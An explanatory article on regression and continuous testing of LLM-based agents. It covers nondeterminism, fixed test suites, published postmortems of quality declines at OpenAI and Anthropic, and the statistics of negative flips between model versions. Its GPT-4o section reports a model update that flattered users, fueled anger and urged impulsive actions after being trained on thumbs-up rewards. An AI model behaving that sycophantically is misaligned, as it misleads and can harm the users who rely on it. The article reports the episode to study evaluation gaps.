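# Fixed evaluation suites and continuous testing for AI systems that change

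## What a fixed test suite is, and what can change around it

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after each change to a program to check that what worked before still works. A regression is a feature that worked correctly until somebody changed something, often something that looked unrelated. Programmers constantly run into regressions because a fix in one place breaks another, or a later edit undoes an earlier fix. So they keep their tests, add one for each bug they find, and automatically run the whole collection whenever anyone edits the code.

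In ordinary software, a test pairs an input with the exact output it should produce. Suppose an online shop has a function that calculates the refund when a customer returns part of an order. The test supplies an order with a water bottle at $54.04 and a pet bed, marks the bottle as returned, and fails if the refund is anything other than $54.04, even $54.03. The function always gives the same answer for the same input, so when a test passed yesterday and fails today, the cause is nearly always something that changed in between. For the same reason, a single failure among thousands of passes is reason enough to hold a release.

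Teams that build products on AI language models have borrowed the method. They keep a fixed suite, a set of test tasks and grading rules that they leave unchanged so that they can compare successive versions of a system. They rerun it when a new model comes out or when they edit the instructions they give the current one. This works, but less of the original method carries over than you might expect from the shared name.

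### Testing without one exact answer

Suppose the shop now adds a support agent to its chat window. The agent is a language model that talks to customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds by calling the shop's own software. Two customers who type the same words may get different replies, partly by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time.

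In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause was traffic on the server. A server handles many requests together in a batch, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes. Occasionally the rounding difference is enough to swap the top two tokens, and the answers differ from that point on. When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000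 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower. On a smaller model, a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

A test of the support agent can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed anything. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in conventional software.

Exact comparison with an expected answer would not work even if the model were perfectly repeatable, because many different replies can be acceptable. For example, "Your refund of $54.04 is on its way" and "I've sent $54.04 back to your card" would both do. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) treats this as a basic obstacle to checks of the form "expected == actual". The usual solution is to test for properties instead of wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends letting the text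 differ and comparing new outputs with old ones for breaches of constraints, such as a new factual error, a weakened refusal or a leak of sensitive data.

Nobody has a complete list of the properties to test. The shop wants its agent to be "helpful". In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) shows how a team might turn that word into checks that a support chatbot replies within five seconds, gives the customer a next step and avoids jargon. But people don't write down much of what they want, and the model fills in the rest without instructions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet these unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against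 all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather, the figure was 22.9%.

So some of the agent's good behaviors come from the model without the team asking for them. The team may not know which ones these are, and they can disappear when the model changes. Across updates within two model families, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for requirements stated in it. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support information. A fixed suite would detect that loss only if someone had already written a check for it.

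### The refund agent and its tests

Most of the working vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Anthropic describes a task that fits the shop well, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns of conversation. A second language model usually plays the customer.

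A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether an output passes. The refund task needs more than one. Code can search the shop's database for a processed refund and a closed ticket. The refund must appear there even if the agent says it has gone through. Code can also search the log of the agent's actions for the identity check. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, reads the conversation and decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

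Around the model sits the harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory and makes it a working product. A test of "the agent" is always a test of the model and harness together. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that runs the tests.)

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, a widely used public test of customer-service agents, built 115 retail tasks along these lines, with returns, exchanges and a written policy. Their scoring rule is

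r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database at the end matches the single correct outcome. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the facts that the customer asked for, which in one task means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can wander as it likes. This recovers much of the strictness of the old refund test by moving it from the words to the result, though it took work to get there. The policy had to allow exactly one right outcome for each customer, so the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and went back over those with low success rates, looking for ambiguities.

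### Regression suites and capability suites

The shop can use tasks like these in two ways, which require different tasks. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, such as a plain refund under $100 or a polite refusal when the order hasn't arrived yet. The team reruns it to check that the agent still handles them. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so that the team can see improvement. For example, one of the harder τ-bench customers wants to return a bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts.

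Anthropic advises that a regression suite should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. A high pass rate makes real losses easier to detect. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks half the time, its total can easily change by ten between two runs through chance alone, so a real loss of five tasks would be hard to notice. If it passes each task 99% of the time, the total rarely changes by more than three, so a fall of five probably reflects a real loss. Failures are also few enough at that level for a person to read every one.

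The target is nearly 100% because, as *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out, an isolated failure no longer proves a fault. Individual answers flip too often. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tracked toxic comment detection across five early OpenAI models and found that 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong over the updates. Both teams prefer to flag a slice, a set of related tasks, when its combined score falls below a threshold. For the shop, a slice might be every task about damaged goods.

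A capability suite should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. An agent that already passes 95 of 100 tasks can gain only five more, however much better the next model is. The rate should still be above zero, since Anthropic warns that a task is probably broken if a leading model never passes it in many trials. As the agent improves, tasks it has mastered can move to the regression suite.

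Neither suite has to be large at first. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Commey estimates that a set of 50 to 200 cases is small enough to run on every change.

### What moves while the suite stays still

An agent in service changes often. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) lists four versions of the agent that handles card deliveries for the Brazilian bank Nubank. Across these versions, the model changed from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 and then to GPT-5.2. The team also gave the agent tools for choosing a card and for changing a delivery address, blocked duplicate reissues, and added prompt rules on routing and brevity.

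Rerunning a suite tests the current agent, so the score can reflect changes inside the agent but not changes in anything the suite replaces with a frozen copy. Most of the differences below follow from this.

- Model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces. Many businesses use a hosted model, which a provider runs and customers reach over the internet, and the provider can alter its behaviour without changing its name or version (a silent update). A rerun should show any sizeable effect on the tested tasks. The catch is that nothing in the shop's own code has changed, so nothing prompts anyone to do the rerun.

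- Serving software, which runs the weights on chips and directs requests to them. InfoQ (2025) describes a routing error at Anthropic that touched 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A suite would show a fault like that faintly, and only if somebody ran it at the right time and its requests took the faulty route.

- The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. A rerun should show damage to the tasks it covers, and sometimes the damage is hard to miss. When Commey appended generic rules to a prompt for answering from documents with citations, one small model went from 26 passes out of 30 to 9.

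- The harness. A rerun should show a fault here if the tests use the same harness as the customers and reach the faulty part. A suite of short conversations won't reveal a fault that appears only in long ones. Nor will a suite with its own copy of the order system register a new date format in the real one, the kind of small change that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use to probe whether agents are robust.

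- The reasoning-effort setting, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. More thinking generally gives better output, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Lowering the setting should cost points on hard tasks and perhaps none on easy ones, so a capability suite is likelier to show it than a regression suite. The tests also have to use the setting that customers get.

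- Retrieved documents, such as the refund policy that the agent looks up. With a frozen copy in the suite, a rerun shows nothing. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the agent goes on passing against the old policy. If the suite reads the live policy instead, correct answers start to fail, because the answer key still has 30 days in it.

- Users' requests. A rerun can't show this at all. The simulated customers want the same things on every run, while real ones turn up with new products and new phrasings. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which mean the same thing and may not get the same treatment.

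- The grader. The score can move when the agent hasn't, since an LLM judge may itself be a hosted model. A rerun would show a difference and invite the team to blame the wrong component.

### What a pass supports

When the refund agent passes its suite, the team learns that this version handled the suite's tasks under the settings used, according to its graders. People often draw a broader conclusion, such as that the agent works or that the new version is safe to release.

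The graders account for part of the difference between those claims. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the written policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still get full marks because the database ends up in the right state. Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned-up edition of τ-bench's airline tasks that keeps 26 of the original 50. Its curators dropped the others for faults that included ambiguous instructions, dates already in the past, and keys that failed an agent for following the policy because they required it to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel.

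The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Hand-written cases cover only the situations somebody thought of, as Alcobaça and colleagues observe of their own field. The customers who cause trouble are often the ones nobody imagined. Anthropic recommends fixed suites but warns that they can create false confidence when the tasks don't match real use.

The narrow claim is still very useful. A team can run thousands of tasks on every edit without exposing customers to mistakes, and because the tasks and grading rules stay fixed, a clear fall in the score has fairly few possible causes. To conclude that an edit is safe to release, the team also needs evidence that the tasks resemble current traffic, the settings match the live product, and the graders reward what the shop wants. The team can check each of these, but even a 99% pass rate doesn't establish them, and any of them can stop being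 true while the pass rate stays the same.

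## Three declines in quality that users noticed before the tests did

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released changes that made their products worse, although their test results had looked acceptable. After users complained, both companies investigated and published unusually detailed accounts of their tests and the results. The accounts cover three episodes and seven changes.

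### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even when honest ones would have served users better. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some effects were more serious. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fueled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions.

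The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

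Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, fixed suites covering math, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of real users and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Those users liked the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the group was more likely to come back daily.

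No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of its release process.

The A/B test was poorly suited to fill the gap. It measured thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. Those clicks would probably increase whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

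Only hands-on testing by staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", gave a warning. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, based on the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

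In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert (2025) is more sympathetic in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Lambert estimates that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Holding back a model because it feels wrong is hard to defend when nearly all the numbers are good.

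Users complained immediately. On Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

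OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers.

The new tests seem to measure something real, since their results agree fairly well with measurements from live conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real traffic and to elicit flattery. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's faster model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader scored the fixed set and the live conversations, however, and if it did, both results would share its mistakes.

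### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the next episode, which involved three overlapping bugs in the software around Claude and no change to the model's weights. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The earliest decline came from the routing error mentioned in the previous section. From August 5, 2025, it sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more of them. The share peaked at 16% two days later.

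On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Some code had obvious syntax errors.

Around the same date, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token. To save time, this code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make errors only among very unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it could drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, but the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

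Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it also describes spot checks by engineers and early releases to small groups. The evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a stray character may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the task.

The evaluations were also too noisy, and misrouting could have lowered their scores only slightly. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks of one request each, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, four tasks are affected and the suite loses about one pass, which nobody would notice. At 16%, the share in the worst hour, 80 tasks are affected and the suite loses about 16 passes, or 3.2 percentage points.

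The fault was much easier for users to notice. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. People send many messages, so a small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

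This pattern made the complaints hard to interpret. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. In early August the reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and they didn't become persistent enough to prompt an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's routing change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

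Detailed reports from users helped to isolate the bugs, according to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic undid the faulty configuration on September 2 and began deploying the routing fix on September 4. It switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, despite a small loss of efficiency. It also added a release check for out-of-place characters, developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

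InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of conventional unit tests. He has a point, because there is one right answer to which token has the highest probability. An exact test like the $54.04 refund test is therefore possible, and it would be far more sensitive than a score on a coding benchmark. But it would have been hard to write, because the bug came and went depending on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and even whether debugging tools were on.

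### Three changes to Claude Code

Users began complaining about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The weights and serving software were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic decided the change was worthwhile, but many users disagreed. The evaluations couldn't measure how much users would mind the loss in quality. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

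The second change concerned Claude's reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the reasons for an edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, and clears the cache when a session is idle. Returning to a long session can therefore be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an example from the Claude Code team in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour and uses a significant part of their usage limit on one message.

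To reduce this cost, Anthropic shipped a change on March 26 that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code got through human and automated review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that users had left idle and then resumed. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week, and the fix went out on April 10.

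Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. So a careful reading of the code could have caught the bug without testing the system's behavior, although Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after it shipped the bug.

Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed them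 on April 20.

A 3% drop on one of several evaluations could be chance, and a suite needs far more than a hundred tasks to detect a drop that small reliably. Chance is less likely because two models showed the drop, but outsiders can't work out how much less likely because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or evaluations.

At least one user also took measurements. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had gone from studying code before changing it to making edits first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found.

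Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

### Why testing didn't stop them

The seven changes got through for different reasons.

| Change | Time in service | Why testing didn't stop it |
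|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 4 days | No test covered sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts |
| Misrouted requests | 30 days | Noisy evaluations that didn't run continuously on live systems |
| Out-of-place tokens | Up to 8 days | No release check for stray characters, and Claude often recovered |
| Lost top token | About 10 days on Claude Haiku 3.5 | The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations |
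| Lower default effort | 34 days | Evaluations showed a small loss, and Anthropic accepted it |
| Erased reasoning | 15 days | Tests didn't reach resumed sessions, and staff versions hid the bug |
| Word limits | 4 days | The suite was too narrow |

More tasks would have helped catch some of these declines. OpenAI needed tasks likely to elicit flattery, and Anthropic needed a wider range of tasks to test its prompt change. But more short coding tasks would not have exposed the erased reasoning, because none would have left a session idle for an hour. A test for that has to create an idle session first, perhaps by faking the clock.

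Everyday use by staff should cover such states, since programmers leave sessions idle when they take breaks. But this works only if staff use the same product as customers. InfoQ blames the difference between internal and public versions for the missed bugs, and Anthropic's promise to close that gap suggests that it partly agrees. Staff using the public version might still have missed the erased reasoning, because the display change hid that bug in most public command-line sessions as well.

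The test tasks may have been good enough to detect the misrouted requests, but Anthropic needed to run them more often and on the servers customers were using.

OpenAI's testers had already noticed a problem, but OpenAI had no rule about when their doubts should delay a release. It has now adopted one. The rule will presumably hold back some good models too. OpenAI hasn't said how many earlier updates felt wrong to testers but turned out fine, and without that number it's hard to tell how much weight testers' doubts deserve.

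These episodes are also good evidence for fixed tests. Users knew that Claude Code had become worse, but their reports mixed together the effects of three changes that had reached different people at different times. Those reports could not have singled out one line of a system prompt. Engineers identified the line by running the same tasks with and without it. Complaints prompted them to look, but the method would have worked equally well before the release if they had used the broader set then.

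### Changes that tests stopped

We can't infer how often testing fails from three public failures, because companies have little reason to publish accounts of bad updates they caught in time. Testing had some successes even in the GPT-4o episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow them down to a handful. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how bad the rejected versions were.

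The sample also leaves out failures that drew few complaints. All three episodes became public because large numbers of people complained, many of them programmers who use the product all day and can describe what went wrong. A decline that affected only a few users, or that made answers less accurate in a way users couldn't detect, might never have led to an investigation.

The companies also wrote the main accounts themselves. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money and used waiting times as an excuse. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. Outsiders can't check most of this. But both companies admitted embarrassing mistakes, and the Times interviews support OpenAI's main admission, that it released the update despite its own testers' doubts.

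## Comparing two versions on the same tasks

An update can break tasks that used to work while the average score holds steady or rises. Suppose the shop from the first section runs 1,000 test tasks on its support agent, switches to a newer model, and runs them again. The old version passed 800 tasks and the new version passes 820. The totals don't show which tasks changed, so the team compares the results task by task:

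| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 750 | 50 |
| Old version failed | 70 | 130 |

The 50 tasks that went from right to wrong are negative flips, and the 70 that went from wrong to right are positive flips, so the total rises by 20. The total would also have risen by 20 if the update had fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed 150 and broken 130, but those updates would affect the shop's customers very differently.

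Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image recognition, divide by all tasks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the tasks that the old version got right. For the shop:

negative flips ÷ all tasks = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

negative flips ÷ tasks the old version passed = 50 ÷ 800 = 6.25%

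The first figure is the share of all tasks in the suite on which the new version did worse. The second is the chance that the new version fails a task the old version passed. The two are close here only because the old version passed most of the suite.

### How often updates break tasks

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips in early open models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, barely changed between Llama 1 (72.74%) and Llama 2 (72.91%). But 10.27% of all the tasks were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong, and slightly more were positive flips, so about a fifth of the results changed.

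Larger improvements brought fewer negative flips. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy on the same test rose by 8.3 points and only 3.09% of tasks were negative flips. This is partly arithmetic, because every negative flip is a task that the new version fails. A version that fails 2% of tasks can't have negative flips on more than 2% of them.

The choice of denominator matters most when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.41% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. After the update to Phi 1.5, negative flips made up 2.01% of all the problems but 59% of those Phi 1 had solved.

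Echterhoff and colleagues also trained the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new one was wrong, which cut negative flips by up to 40%. This training requires access to the weights, so it is little help to a team that uses a hosted model.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates to more recent open models: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the updates. Flip rates are shares of the tasks the old version passed.

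| Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder math) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

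The average score rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, yet on every benchmark, each new version failed some tasks that the old one had solved. The worst case was Mistral on MATH, where this happened on 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved, although the average score rose by 1.8 points.

Some of these flips are probably due to luck. The models scored only a little better on GPQA than guessing among its four options would, and a lucky guess will usually be wrong the next time. Strong current models fail far fewer of these tasks, so updates to them should break fewer too. The shop can't tell from its average how many tasks an update broke.

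### Trying to predict which tasks will break

If a team could predict negative flips, it could send the risky requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested seven signals that take little computation but require access to a model's internal numbers. Three measure a single model's confidence in its answer, the gap between its top two choices, and how widely it spreads its attention over the prompt. The other four compare the two versions on the same input, for example by measuring how much less probability the new model assigns to the old model's answer.

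They started with the new model's confidence and checked whether adding each of the other signals improved the prediction. Their score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen task that still works, so random guessing would score 0.5.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. The difference between the two models' answer probabilities added a lot, but Sheng and Lu set it aside because it comes close to measuring directly whether the answer changed. On MATH, signals that compare the two models' token probabilities helped for three of the five updates. On programming tasks, these signals helped more often than any others, but not reliably. One of them raised the score by 0.215 for Gemma on HumanEval and lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral. Each HumanEval comparison contained only 10 to 17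 negative flips, so these figures are rough.

On MMLU-Pro, the old model's confidence was a good guide to which answers an update would break, with the least confident answers most at risk. It scored 0.74 to 0.84 there, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, which is not much better than chance.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of three combinations of update and benchmark, by 1.8 points, or about three of the benchmark's 164 tasks. In the other two, using the old model for these requests lost roughly as many correct answers as it gained. For now, a team has to run the tasks to find out which ones an update broke.

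### Flips in a system that hasn't changed

Sheng and Lu took one answer per task and counted every change from right to wrong. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some tasks flip when nothing has changed. If the agent passes a task 90% of the time, the chance that it passes on one run and fails on the next is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The task will therefore appear as a negative flip in 9% of reruns of an unchanged system, or 25% if its pass rate is 50%. An unchanged agent rerun on 556 tasks, each with a 90% pass rate, would show about 50 negative flips, as many as in the shop's example, and about 50 positive ones.

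The team should therefore compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, a "null test" on two samples from the same model. If the shop finds 40 negative flips between two runs of the old version and 50 between the old and new versions, the update probably accounts for about ten.

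People who train models have to allow for another kind of chance, because training the same design twice produces two different models. Yan and colleagues found that two image classifiers differing only in their random starting point were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of images. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) changed only the random seed when training a language model on four tasks, and 2.3% to 4.2% of examples became negative flips. Some of the flips in *MUSCLE* probably have this cause, since each base model in that study had its own newly trained task-specific add-on.

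### Running each task several times

Comparing two runs of the old version shows roughly how many flips between pass and fail are noise, but not which ones. To find that out, the team has to run each task several times on both versions and compare the pass rates.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied. From Llama 3 to 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, but 10.3% of questions got reliably worse and 11.0% got reliably better. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 12.7% worse and 15.3% better. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects, with Llama 3.1 getting worse at physics and Qwen 3 getting worse at law.

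Single runs were a poor substitute for the ten trials. For Llama, comparing one answer per version flagged 329 questions as changed, but the ten trials showed no reliable change in 83 of them (25%). Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the ten trials identified as changed, because a question's pass rate can fall from 90% to 60% without the single answer changing.

But Cacioli's rule for a "reliable" change seems too lenient. For Llama, it counts a move from five passes in ten to seven as reliable, yet two sets of ten trials on an unchanged question with a 50% pass rate will differ by at least two passes about half the time. Many changes were too large for chance to explain, though. Among the Llama questions that Cacioli classed as changed, half moved by at least five passes in ten, which an unchanged question would do at most 4% of the time. So there was real churn,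 though probably less than the headline figures suggest.

Repeated trials also allow two other scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. For a task with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a pass rate of 90% and five trials, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep one that works, such as code with its own tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, suits the refund agent better, because each customer gets only one attempt and the shop needs every attempt to work.

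A team should calculate these scores for each task and then average them. Suppose two agents both pass 50% of trials. One always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^5 is 50%. The other passes each task half the time, so its pass^5 is about 3%. The first agent is much easier to work with, since the shop can find out which requests it can't handle and send them to a person.

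Repeated trials also make comparisons of the total score more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. If an unchanged agent passes each of 200 tasks 90% of the time, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 3 points with one trial per task and 1.3 points with five. But extra trials can't make up for missing kinds of task, since 50 tasks run ten times each still cover only 50 situations.

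### Testing whether the total has moved

The shop's agent gained 20 tasks, and the team wants to know whether chance could explain that. The usual method is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail, since they give no reason to prefer either version. If the two versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive. With b negative and c positive flips, the test calculates

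(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (50 − 70)² ÷ (50 + 70) = 400 ÷ 120 = 3.33

If two versions are equally good, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual threshold for a significant result. A value of 3.33 corresponds to a p-value of 0.068, so the gain of 20 tasks could plausibly be luck. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 tasks would give a p-value of 0.25.

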